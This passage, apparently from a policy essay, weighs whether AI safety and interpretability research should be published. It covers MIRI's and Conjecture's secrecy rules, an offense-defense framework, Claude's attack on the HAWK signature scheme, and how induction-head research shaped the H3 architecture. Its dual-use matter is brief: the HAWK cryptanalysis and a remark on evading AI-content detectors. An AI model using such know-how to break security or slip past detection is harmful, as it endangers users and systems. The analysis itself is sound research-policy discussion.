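The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, takes a similar approach. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those with the most capable models send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on the risks of each model. They publish summaries of these documents where doing so is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

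EU law requires companies to disclose more than California law does about how they build their models. Under the AI Act, developers must document their design choices, training methods and computing power, and give this information to the AI Office on request. Officials must keep it confidential. This partly answers the complaint that a safety score means little to someone who doesn't know how the company trained the model, since officials can find out, although independent scientists can't.

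Both regimes are now in operation. The EU's duties have applied since August 2025, and the AI Act's timetable gave the Commission power to enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. In the United States, New York and Illinois have followed California with frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. California is still settling how SB 53 will work in practice. Singer and colleagues discuss several open questions, including which companies it should cover and how detailed their frameworks have to be.

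### The objection from commercial interest

A company that follows the split norm keeps its trade secrets, publishes research that makes it look responsible, and can describe the arrangement as a safety measure. Similar suspicion is one reason Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, found Anthropic's *Core views* unpersuasive. In his notes on the document, he objects that it never discusses incentives, although the company's founders, funders and employees all have enormous incentives to speed up. He thinks that if they intend to resist these, they need to explain how.

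Defenders can answer that a norm isn't wrong just because companies profit from it. If secrecy about training methods reduces danger, it does so whatever the company's motive, and people are more likely to follow a norm that requires little sacrifice. This is a good answer, but outsiders can't tell from secrecy alone whether a company cares about safety or only about money, because either kind would keep its training methods secret.

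They can learn more from cases where safety and profit conflict. Under the norm, a company should publish evaluations that make its own product look bad and safety techniques that would improve its competitors' products. DeepMind reportedly blocked unflattering comparisons, which would violate the norm, while Anthropic followed it by publishing Constitutional AI. Anthropic probably also lost ground by holding Claude back in 2022, since OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the lead with the public. These examples are only modest evidence of sincerity, because publishing also brings a company prestige and helps it recruit. As Bostrom observed, talented researchers like to work where they can build a reputation.

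The objection is most serious when someone has to decide which category a piece of research belongs to. A company that classifies its own work could easily label a lucrative safety technique "capabilities research". The disclosure laws only partly solve this, because SB 53 lets developers make their own redactions, and companies also influence the laws. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry.

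### The objection from rediscovery

Withholding a method helps only until rivals have it, which may be soon. According to CFG, open-weight models catch up with the abilities of closed ones in a few months. Some people also argue that advancing capabilities does little harm if somebody else would soon have done the same work. The forum post *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* rejects this as a general excuse. It accepts that speeding up AI may sometimes be necessary, but argues that justifying it requires much stronger evidence than people usually assume.

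A delay of a few months matters more if such delays add up. Suppose the field needs ten new methods to reach some dangerous level of ability, and secrecy makes each take three months longer to find. The total delay is 30 months if each method builds on the one before, but only three if researchers can look for all ten at once. Real research is presumably somewhere in between.

The objection is harder to answer in Bostrom's example, where the leader needs six months for safety work. If competitors catch up in a few months, secrecy may not give the leader enough time to stop. Publishing everything would leave it even less time, so the objection doesn't favour openness here, but it does suggest that withholding papers won't be enough to make a pause possible. Competitors also learn by hiring one another's staff and studying one another's products, which a publication norm doesn't prevent.

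A secret also becomes harder to keep as more companies discover it. If five companies find the same method and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping it private, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A company that doesn't believe the method is dangerous has little reason to keep it private unless doing so helps it commercially.

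## The case for keeping some interpretability research private

The split norm treats interpretability as safe to publish. Nate Soares thinks this may stop being true if interpretability succeeds. Soares, a researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the 2023 request to stop advancing capabilities under which Hendrycks defended transparency research. According to *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, MIRI started in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, and turned to making such AI safe around 2003.

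### Soares's argument

Understanding why a model works makes it easier to improve. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Soares therefore encouraged interpretability researchers to keep their work closed if it could significantly advance capabilities. A reader of the post noted that developers had improved their models largely by tinkering with the design and seeing what helped, and suggested that they may start looking to interpretability for ideas because tinkering gets expensive as models grow. The reader knew of only two papers in which interpretability had already informed the design of language models, and the usual example, Hungry Hungry Hippos, had appeared only a few months earlier.

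Soares guessed in 2023 that interpretability research wasn't close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected that a field good enough to make a real difference to safety would find serious capability improvements along the way, and would have to go private before it found them. If he is right, Hendrycks's point that interpretability hasn't advanced capabilities so far gives little reassurance about publishing later work.

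It may also be hard to recognise a dangerous insight in time. MIRI's *2018 update* (2018), much of which Soares wrote, illustrates this with two ideas from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the rounding errors in a computer's calculations by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound. This makes the calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory was central to how people discovered machine learning, even though it can't itself recognise a picture of a cat. An engineer can even build a program that does so without thinking much about probability. MIRI wanted to spread any insights like interval arithmetic as widely as possible, but thought it might take years to tell whether an insight was like that or more like probability theory.

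Another reader took the argument further than Soares did, reasoning that the ability to steer a powerful AI system is itself a valuable capability, so almost any successful safety research would also be capabilities research. On that view, nearly everything useful would have to be secret. Soares's version is more workable because it applies only to insights that would significantly advance capabilities, but somebody has to judge which ones those are.

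### A closed network

Soares proposed a network of people from different organisations who study how modern AI systems work. Members would share their findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He didn't say how to run it. One reader suggested central lists of trusted people and organisations, nondisclosure agreements, standard levels of security and perhaps a forum off the public internet, and accepted that research would become less efficient.

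The most awkward membership question is whether to include interpretability researchers from the big AI companies. They have access to the strongest models, so a network without them would lose a lot. But some of their colleagues work on improving those models, so a member might have to hide a finding from the rest of the company.

Breaches would be difficult to detect. A leaked finding may leave a message or a paper to trace, but a member who quietly uses the finding to train a better model may leave nothing, since companies now seldom publish their training methods. And when the same idea turns up at another company, its researchers may have thought of it themselves.

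The network would therefore depend heavily on trust. The safety company Conjecture wanted organisations to share secrets in much this way. In its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), it acknowledged that trust between organisations rested mostly on the threat of a ruined reputation, but thought this was enough because the field was small. The threat is probably less adequate now, after several years of rapid growth in the field.

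A larger network is also more likely to leak, just as a method is harder to keep secret once several companies have it. Conjecture calculated that a group of 30 people has a 74% chance of leaking nothing if each is 99% reliable, 21% if each is 95% reliable, and 4% if each is 90% reliable. Even at 99% reliability, a leak becomes more likely than not once the network reaches 69 people. This is a particular difficulty for Soares, who likes interpretability partly because large numbers of people can contribute to it bit by bit.

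### MIRI's undisclosed research

MIRI had already tried secrecy on its own in 2018, when it announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific expected safety benefit. MIRI hoped to find new foundations for AI that people could understand from the outset, whereas interpretability research usually tries to explain existing models. But MIRI shared the worry that understanding might help people build stronger systems.

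MIRI also expected secrecy to speed up its research. Its researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose effect on capabilities they hadn't thought through. They said they thought more freely in closed rooms, where everyone knew nothing would get out without a long process. Secrecy would also let them spend less time explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders. MIRI compared such ideas to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell had condensed them into a few equations.

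MIRI also expected keeping research private to have substantial drawbacks. It would be harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get feedback, and MIRI would be giving less help to safety researchers elsewhere. The difficulties with recruitment and funding turned out to be manageable, at least for a while. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported that recruitment was going well, and in 2020 MIRI received about $6.4 million without holding a formal fundraiser.

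In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the undisclosed project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. MIRI still kept most of its other research private by default, though it published some mathematical work on agents and reasoning. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its main priorities instead of research.

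This is weak evidence against secrecy, because ambitious research often fails in the open too. But secrecy made the failure less useful to others. An outsider who might have told Soares which of his three explanations was right hadn't seen the work, and another group could unknowingly repeat the mistake. Secrecy may also put off donors. In the comments on *MIRI’s 2025 fundraiser*, one reader complained that withholding most of its work seemed a poor strategy for an organisation seeking money from the public. A MIRI employee replied that secrecy wasn't why MIRI didn't publish full lists of its results, and that MIRI mainly wanted the freedom to try strange projects without justifying each one.

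*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023) describes working under such rules. In September 2022, Kwa joined a small team that Soares advised. Soares kept many of his ideas even from the team because he considered them close to capabilities insights, and Kwa understood that the team needed Soares's approval to pass on the ones he did share. Soares later said that the agreement left such decisions to the team's leader, Vivek Hebbar. Members could share their own ideas freely, but first they had to work out whether an idea had grown out of one of Soares's. Kwa said this discouraged them from sharing anything.

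The team produced little in its year of work. When its members discussed the project with an outside researcher, they heard criticisms that would have made Kwa leave earlier. MIRI had expected to give up better feedback, among other things, and the lack of it may have wasted months of several people's work. Another member, Jeremy Gillen, had a much better experience and found the rules basically reasonable.

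In the comments on *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience*, Kwa later made a rough estimate of the risk that the team had been guarding against. Kwa multiplied the chance that Soares's way of thinking would help people build stronger AI by the chance that it would spread to them. Kwa put the first at 15%, and the second at 15% if the team was careful or 50% if its members talked to lots of people but didn't publish. Talking freely would then raise the risk from about 2% to 7.5%. Kwa had previously put the first number at 45%, which would triple both results. Kwa stressed that these were very rough guesses, but they explain why sensible people disagreed about the rules. Most of the disagreement was about how valuable the secret ideas were, which nobody outside could check.

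### Conjecture's information-hazard policy

Conjecture wrote much more detailed rules. Its policy of July 2022 was meant to prevent accidental leaks, not to defeat spies, and it sorted projects into three levels:

- secret, which only named individuals could know about;
- private, which Conjecture could share with chosen groups, such as another safety organisation;
- public.

Every secret or private project at Conjecture had a list of who knew about it, and Connor Leahy, who ran the company, had access to all of them. Anyone could ask to start a project in secret, and Leahy needed a good reason to refuse. Making a private project public was harder, because every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to agree. Conjecture would dismiss anyone who leaked on purpose, including its leaders, but promised to be lenient about honest mistakes.

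Besides protecting new discoveries, the rules barred employees from revealing that Conjecture was using, or even interested in, a published technique for training models faster, since this would draw attention to the technique. Employees also had to keep secrets from each other, much as scientists did on the wartime atomic bomb project. Conjecture recognised that this would take an emotional toll, because its staff were mostly young immigrants who socialised mainly with their colleagues and wouldn't be able to discuss their work with many of them. It also noted that stressed or isolated people are more likely to leak.

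Readers of the policy were more worried about delay. One warned that consulting outsiders can make a decision take months instead of days, and that a busy coordinator could hold up every project. The same reader thought Leahy would struggle to plan the company's strategy if nobody else knew all its secrets.

It is hard to tell whether the policy worked. Conjecture planned to review it every quarter, and one reader asked for a public update after six months, while noting that an update might itself leak something. That November, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022), in *Conjecture*, looked back on the company's first eight months. But there seems to be no public account of how many leaks the rules prevented or how much research they delayed, so the policy is more useful as a model for other organisations to adapt than as evidence that secrecy works.

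### The cost to safety research

The best-known reply to this way of thinking came from a pseudonymous forum user, 307th, in October 2023. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that people worried about AI had become so afraid of speeding it up that they were damaging their own work. Withholding safety research, it argues, keeps it from the people building the most powerful systems, and the research gets worse when researchers stop talking freely to one another. This slows AI only a little, because most developers don't share their worries and carry on as before.

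307th also argued that working out how to build a safe general AI will necessarily involve learning how to build a general AI, so people who avoid research that might help capabilities will avoid the most promising safety research too. 307th took this as a reason to stop worrying about speeding up AI, but it also supports Soares's case for doing the research in private. MIRI's privacy policy was meant to stop researchers from avoiding such topics, so this part of the criticism applies better to people who give up a line of research than to people who don't publish it.

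How much harm secrecy does also depends on how interpretability advances. If progress comes from a few great insights, a small group might find them in private. But a reader of Soares's post argued that it depends partly on good tools, which improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them. The reader would accept AI reaching a given level six months early, over five years, if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. By the trade-off in the previous section, losing those six months, a tenth of the time, is worthwhile if the tools make safety research more than about 11% faster (0.1/0.9). Good tools could plausibly do that, although they might also speed up AI by much more than six months.

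Another commenter thought MIRI's own history supported 307th's argument. MIRI had been one of the first organisations to work on AI safety but no longer led the discussion, and the commenter attributed this partly to how little it had published in the field since the mid-2010s.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, agreed that sharing makes safety research better and faster, but defended some secrecy. He would keep an idea private if, assuming it's correct, other people are bound to discover it on the way to building powerful AI. He might go on thinking about it, and would discuss it openly once somebody else had published it. This works best when safety researchers don't need the idea yet, because otherwise they lose whatever they could have built on it in the meantime.

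Soares had already conceded much of this. He accepted that secrecy does real harm to research and that closing the field would hinder the growth it needed. He granted that openness could in principle improve humanity's chances while bringing powerful AI sooner, but doubted that it would in practice. He thought it far more important to stop people publishing direct capabilities research. He had no good solution, left researchers to weigh the drawbacks themselves, and said he mainly wanted people to be able to discuss the trade-off.

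Given so many concessions, Soares and his critics might have agreed about most of the interpretability papers of 2023, but they would have had more trouble agreeing on when to stop publishing. Kwa suggested that a team could work in public until it started getting impressive results, then go private. Someone objected that the earlier papers would already have given information away. Kwa replied that machine learning researchers follow impressive results and don't work out everything the published literature implies.

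Soares wanted researchers to make their work private before they reached the dangerous results, which requires them to anticipate those results. A group that suddenly stops publishing may also alert its competitors that it has found something. An organisation that is secretive from the start, as MIRI was with its new research in 2018, avoids this, but it faces the drawbacks of secrecy even in years when it has nothing dangerous to hide.

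## The case for deciding paper by paper

Soares wanted to keep only some interpretability research private, so somebody would have to judge each result. Other researchers would do this for AI research in general. They think how a paper is released should depend on what it contains, and much less on whether it is called capabilities, interpretability or evaluation. It is hard to specify what to look for. The most careful attempt focuses on misuse rather than on how fast AI is advancing. The aim is to identify when publishing a result helps people who want to cause harm more than it helps people trying to stop them.

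### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) list the factors that they think determine whether publishing research does more to help people misuse it or to help others protect against misuse. They focus on deliberate misuse and leave out the ordinary benefits of science, so they offer the list as one input to a publication decision.

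The first consideration is whether attackers would get the knowledge even if it weren't published. Some have the expertise and money to discover it themselves, and they may then share it with others. The more likely attackers are to get the knowledge anyway, the less harm publication adds.

Attackers also have to notice a paper, understand it and be able to use it. It may contain everything they need, or they may also need a lot of money and further knowledge. Even a paper about defence can help them, since knowing how a detection system works makes it easier to evade.

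The people who gain most from a paper are skilled enough to apply it but not to have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone", and it differs for each part of a release. A new insight mainly helps experts who had narrowly missed it. Code helps less skilled people, because experts can write their own from the paper. A model's weights help people who can't afford to train one.

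On the defenders' side, Shevlane and Dafoe again ask what people would have known without the paper. If a technology has one obvious misuse, a warning about it is redundant. If a system has many hidden weaknesses, learning about a particular one is valuable. Three more factors then matter:

- how many extra people will work on a defence because of the paper;
- whether a good defence exists, which depends on how deep the weakness goes, whether defenders can detect an attack, and whether detecting it is enough;
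- how much it costs to put the defence in place everywhere. A company can fix its website centrally, but someone has to replace locks door by door.

The larger the possible harm, the more it magnifies the result in either direction. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude the popular consideration that another group will soon publish the same thing. They think authors should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

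### Why AI differs from software flaws

The framework explains why publishing a software flaw after giving the maker time to respond tends to work in computer security. The maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, because finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

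AI researchers had borrowed this reasoning to defend publishing their own work, but Shevlane and Dafoe thought it often didn't fit. In one case they cite, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. The fraud exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, a weakness that nobody can patch and few people would want to.

Detecting AI-generated material helps, but attackers can train their systems to evade the detectors. Grover's developers, who built a model that writes fake news, found that articles that got past a detector were harder to catch unless the detector could train on many of them. A detector for fake voices might also have to monitor ordinary calls, and would sometimes flag real people.

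Another reason defenders may gain less from AI papers is that they are often large technology companies, which employ many AI researchers and are among the most likely to make the same discovery themselves. Some governments that spread disinformation could probably make it too, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging all attackers by the most capable ones. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

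AI and computer security were easier to separate in 2020. AI models now find flaws in software and cryptography, and the comparison to computer security fits much better when a company publishes one of these flaws.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message or website is genuine. Its designers built it to withstand quantum computers and had entered it in a competition to set new US standards. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that the model Claude Mythos Preview found in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from one researcher. The attack reduced the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

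HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition the next day. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they confirmed the attack and said the straightforward repairs, such as doubling its parameters, would make HAWK uncompetitive.

Almost every factor in the framework favoured publication. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so an attacker had no system to break into, and the larger versions were still impractical to attack. Withdrawing the scheme was a complete defence and didn't disrupt users.

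Other people were close to the same result. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, points out that HAWK's designers already knew most of the attack's ingredients. In June another team had published what looked like an even stronger attack, though Saarinen, working with AI tools, showed within ten days that it didn't work as claimed. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that, later the same week, a human reached results similar to Claude's. Unless the announcement had helped that person, keeping Claude's results secret would have delayed similar findings by only a few days.

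The overnight withdrawal was also less sudden than it looks, because Anthropic had shown the designers the attack in June, giving them at least four weeks to check it before it became public.

A practical attack on a cryptographic scheme in everyday use would be much harder to handle. It might resemble a 2003 case that Shevlane and Dafoe discuss, in which a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The researcher knew of no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys, so burglars could have used the paper long before most landlords changed their locks. Anthropic has not said what it would do if a model found such a flaw in deployed cryptography. It wants universities, governments and companies to help work out an answer.

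The announcement also revealed that an AI model could find, for about $100,000, a flaw that experts had missed in two years of review. Withdrawing HAWK did not undo that disclosure. Designers now have reason to check their other schemes, but attackers also know what to try. The work counts as an evaluation because it tests what a model can do, so someone following the split norm would publish it. But a working attack on the encryption that banks use would also count as an evaluation, and hardly anyone would want to publish that without warning.

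### Criteria for interpretability papers

Few people worry that criminals will misuse an interpretability paper. The usual worry is spillover, and in 2023 two safety researchers proposed criteria for dealing with it. They would normally publish, because public work attracts newcomers, brings feedback and makes the field respectable. Their exceptions depend on how much a result could advance capabilities compared with how much it helps make AI safe. They judged some common kinds of work like this:

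- A foundational insight into how models work carries the most risk, because it could change how developers design or train them.
- A detection technique carries less. An example is probing, which tests whether a model's internal activity contains a particular piece of information.
- More evidence for something already known, such as one more "circuit" (a group of parts inside a model that together do a particular job), carries very little.

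Risky work would go first to a few trusted people and organisations. Beyond them, the two researchers listed wider audiences in order: readers of a specialist forum, readers of a public preprint, and attendees of a large conference. Each audience is larger than the last, and a smaller share of it cares about safety. The researchers admitted that this order isn't reliable, because a forum post can go viral.

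They advised authors who were unsure to ask someone more senior, and told beginners without a mentor not to worry much. They also expected a small number of findings to have most of the effect, good or bad. An author who has published five minor results without harm has therefore learned little about whether publishing a major one is safe.

When the two asked other researchers for their views, Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, thought that choosing what to study mattered more than choosing what to publish, since research that would directly cause harm if published is probably not worth doing. But researchers would then have to decide when they know even less about the result. Some commenters on the proposal wanted nearly everything published. They argued that far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, so publicity helps interpretability more.

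The most damaging comment came from a reader who expected any real understanding of a network to help people control it and improve it about equally. The reader doubted that anyone could identify the exceptions in advance, and thought they might become clear only years after publication. If the reader is right, judging each paper separately achieves very little. A major insight would help more with both control and improvement than a minor one, but the ratio between the two effects would be about the same, and the criteria depend on that ratio.

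The two researchers partly agreed. They thought better interpretability tools would probably be more useful for both safety and capabilities. Their ranking is useful only if the ratio of these benefits varies enough from paper to paper for an author to notice.

### Releasing a result in steps

Deciding paper by paper also lets researchers release some parts of their work and withhold others. In 2019, OpenAI publicly described GPT-2 but withheld the weights of the larger versions, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It called the policy "staged release" and an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security. It released larger versions over the next months and the full model in November.

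By then two master's students at Brown University had built and published their own version to show that a malicious person could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the roughly one-month delay common for disclosing software flaws. A month makes sense when someone is writing a patch, but no equivalent fix was coming for convincing fake text. The students' success suggests that withholding weights gains little time once the method is public, at least against people with their skills. Withholding them probably did more to stop people who could have run the model but couldn't have rebuilt it.

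Other critics had said that GPT-2 was useless for propaganda because its text was so hard to direct, but researchers elsewhere soon began to fix this. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded from this that authors judging a paper should consider the family of models and methods likely to follow, rather than the weaknesses of the model in it. This is partly a return to judging categories, though much narrower ones than "interpretability" or "capabilities".

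A recent proposal turns staged disclosure into a standard procedure. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, sets out a "disclosure ladder" with four levels:

- **L0, public.** The authors release the code, the testing procedure, the overall results, a summary of what remains uncertain, and as much of the data as the law allows.
- **L1, public with redactions.** They release the same material but remove prompts, weights or details of attacks that could add to capabilities, and record why.
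- **L2, controlled access.** They give the sensitive material to vetted outsiders, who try to repeat the work or find faults in it under agreed terms.
- **L3, delayed release.** They announce immediately that they are holding something back and why, then release it once the risk has fallen or defences exist.

L1 limits what people see, L2 limits who sees it, and L3 limits when they see it, so the levels aren't really ranked by secrecy, and one project can use several. Anthropic's handling of HAWK began much like L2, with the designers among the vetted outsiders, and ended with publication. OpenAI's handling of GPT-2's weights was close to L3.

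Navaie wants outsiders to be able to check a safety claim without learning how to build the system. Drug companies do something similar when they publish trial plans and data on side effects but not how they make the drug. The ladder suits weights, prompts and data, which authors can remove from a paper, but it works less well for ideas. If a paper's whole content is a more efficient way to design a model, little is left after redaction, and competitors would learn from the public notice that L3 requires that there was something to look for.

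### A worked example

People who want to decide paper by paper need some way to weigh a gain in safety against a gain in capability. The following calculation is purely illustrative, and the numbers in it are invented. Let *S* be the months of safety progress that a paper adds and *C* the months of capability progress it causes. Let *k* be the number of months of safety progress that would make up for one month of capability progress, and *p* the chance that others will publish the same thing soon anyway. Then

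net value of publishing = (1 − *p*)(*S* − *kC*).

A positive result favours publishing. If *k* is 1, a month of one simply cancels out a month of the other.

| Imaginary paper | *S* | *C* | *p* | Value if *k* = 1 | Value if *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability tool | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.75 | 0 |
| Interpretability finding that suggests a cheaper architecture | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | −1 | −5.5 |
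| Method for training models more efficiently | 0.2 | 2 | 0.95 | −0.09 | −0.39 |

When *k* is 1, publishing the tool does net good and publishing the finding does net harm, although both are interpretability research. Publishing the finding also does far more harm than publishing the efficiency method, which is capabilities research that somebody else is almost certain to publish. A researcher who followed the split norm would publish the tool and the finding and withhold the method, for a total of −0.25. Publishing all three gives −0.34, and publishing only the tool gives +0.75.

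The example makes field labels look worse than they may be, because it contains one dangerous finding for every useful tool. If there were ten such tools for each finding, the split norm would score 6.5 and perfect judgement 7.5. Most researchers would probably accept that loss to avoid judging every paper, particularly as their judgement wouldn't be perfect. The usefulness of labels therefore depends on how often work on understanding AI produces dangerous findings.

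The choice of *k* matters at least as much. Publishing is worthwhile only when *k* is below *S*/*C*, which is 4 for the tool, 1/3 for the finding and 1/10 for the method. Someone who sees no harm in faster AI progress would set *k* at zero and publish everything, while someone who thinks losing a month outweighs gaining four months of safety work would withhold even the tool. Two people could agree on every fact about a paper and still disagree about releasing it, so deciding case by case doesn't avoid the argument over whether AI is advancing too fast.

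As in the earlier calculation about rivals, a high *p* can make a bad paper look trivial because it lowers the stakes without changing which side comes out ahead. An author with the efficiency method sees only 0.09 months at stake, which a line on a CV could easily outweigh. But *p* is high partly because other authors reason in the same way. If the whole field withheld such methods, *p* would fall towards zero and each author would have 1.8 months at stake, twenty times as much. This is a good argument for leaving *p* out when setting a norm for a field, as Shevlane and Dafoe recommend. A lone author who knows that nobody else will hold back has more reason to include it.

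Redaction can change the answer too. Suppose removing the passage that points to the cheaper architecture lowers *S* to 0.8 and *C* to 0.4. With *k* at 1, the value of publishing rises from −1 to +0.2. Whether *C* would fall that far depends on how easily a good engineer could guess what was missing.

### Authors as judges of their own work

The author will usually have to estimate *S* and *C*, and is badly placed to do so. Researchers need publications to get jobs and recognition, and those who study the inside of models may not know what an engineer could do with their results. If the finding's author estimates *C* at 0.8 instead of 3, publishing will seem slightly beneficial. A company that wants to keep a result secret may instead exaggerate the danger of publishing it.

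One answer is to involve outsiders. Navaie wants a committee to approve every decision to withhold part of a safety paper. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert. To approve a restriction, they would have to record:

- who might misuse the material, and how;
- how likely and how serious the harm is;
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it;
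- which level of the ladder applies;
- when, or under what conditions, they will look at the decision again.

The members would sign a public log showing what kind of material they had withheld, without revealing the material itself. Anyone could challenge a restriction, and a committee with at least half its members new to the case would then review it. Navaie intends these rules to prevent authors from using information hazards as an excuse to hide whatever they like.

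This would deal with unjustified secrecy much better than with careless publication. The committee meets only when authors want to hold something back, so an author who wrongly thinks a paper is harmless never goes before it. To catch that mistake, somebody would have to screen papers whose authors see no problem, before a preprint appears. Assigning two outside readers to each safety paper that the main conferences accepted in 2026 would have meant about 2,000 assessments, not counting rejected papers or capabilities research. A short checklist could reduce the work by picking out the few papers that need a closer look, but the authors would presumably fill it in and could make the same mistake there.

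When the necessary knowledge is proprietary, Navaie would let a company's own safety team replace the outside expert, but claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk would still need a named outside reviewer. Companies may not welcome that reviewer, since some have already sought control over what outside evaluators publish. A company that accepted review when its competitors did not would also face costs and delays that they avoided. Navaie therefore suggests that conferences require such practices for papers about safety. Under this proposal, funders would also set aside 5–10% of their safety-research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims, and regulators would write similar requirements into codes of practice and procurement rules.

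The scheme is untested and differs greatly from current practice. In a pilot check of ten AI safety papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim.

Reviewers could at least apply the same *k* to every paper and ask what would happen if the whole field followed their decision. An author racing to publish has little reason to do either. Reviewers would still be guessing at *S* and *C*, but they would gain less from a convenient guess.

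## How often understanding AI systems has helped to build stronger ones

Anyone guessing how an interpretability paper will affect capabilities would want to know how earlier papers affected them. Hendrycks challenged people to name one major advance that such work had decisively influenced. The usual answer is a chain of papers that starts with a small pattern-copying mechanism inside transformers and now leads, with some gaps, to several of the strongest open-weight models.

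### Induction heads

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads control how much each token draws on each earlier one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text mentions "Harry Potter" and later says "Harry" again, these heads make "Potter" more likely to come next. It takes two heads, in different layers of the model:

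1. The earlier head copies into each token some information about the token before it, so "Potter" now carries a sign that it followed "Harry".
2. When "Harry" appears again, the later head, which is the induction head proper, searches for a token with that sign, finds "Potter" and raises its probability.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so the model isn't just reciting phrases from its training data.

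The Anthropic team hoped that reverse-engineering models would help researchers fix current safety problems and anticipate later ones. It also wanted to understand in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its input without any change to its weights, because this ability makes behaviour after a long text harder to predict. Induction heads seemed to explain much of in-context learning. They formed during the same short stretch of training in which models acquired most of the ability, and disabling them in small models removed much of it. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational.

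### Hungry Hungry Hippos

Attention is expensive because it compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state space model avoids this by keeping a running summary of fixed size and updating it with each new token:

*x*ᵢ = *A* *x*ᵢ₋₁ + *B* *u*ᵢ

*y*ᵢ = *C* *x*ᵢ + *D* *u*ᵢ

Here *u*ᵢ is the new input, *x*ᵢ is the summary and *y*ᵢ is the output. Training sets the matrices *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*. The amount of computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but in 2022 these models were still clearly worse than transformers at language.

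Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used Olsson and colleagues' account of in-context learning to look for the reason. They gave small models two artificial tests. In the induction-head test, a special marker appears somewhere in a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model must produce the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and must then give the number paired with one of the letters. The percentages below are for two-layer models. S4D and Gated State Spaces are older state space designs.

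| Design | Induction-head test | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular token, and comparing tokens across the sequence. They designed the H3 layer to supply both. It makes three different projections of the input, *Q*, *K* and *V*, and combines them as

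*Q* ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(*K*) ⊙ *V*),

where ⊙ means multiplying number by number. Suppose the layer has to remember that "a" goes with 3. The shift part holds the last few tokens, so when 3 arrives the layer still has a record that "a" came just before it. Multiplying by *V* lets the 3 through only in that case, and the diagonal part then stores it for the rest of the sequence. Multiplying by *Q* releases it when "a" comes up again. The layer does much the same job as an induction head, with cheaper parts.

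It also helped with real text. Fu and colleagues trained models with about 125 million weights on web pages and measured their perplexity, the exponential of the log-perplexity described earlier. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Design | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
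| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

An ordinary transformer scored 20.6. H3 without any attention nearly matched it, a large improvement on the older design. But the version that beat the transformer, by 1.0 point, was a hybrid of H3 and two attention layers, and the older design with two attention layers also beat the transformer, by 0.8 points. The hybrid wasn't a new idea either, since Fu and colleagues compare theirs with an earlier one that used Gated State Spaces.

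Larger hybrids, with up to 2.7 billion weights, also predicted text better than transformers of the same size, and one with 1.3 billion weights generated text up to 2.4 times as fast. Some of the paper's other gains came from a faster way to run the calculations on existing chips, which was unrelated to induction heads.

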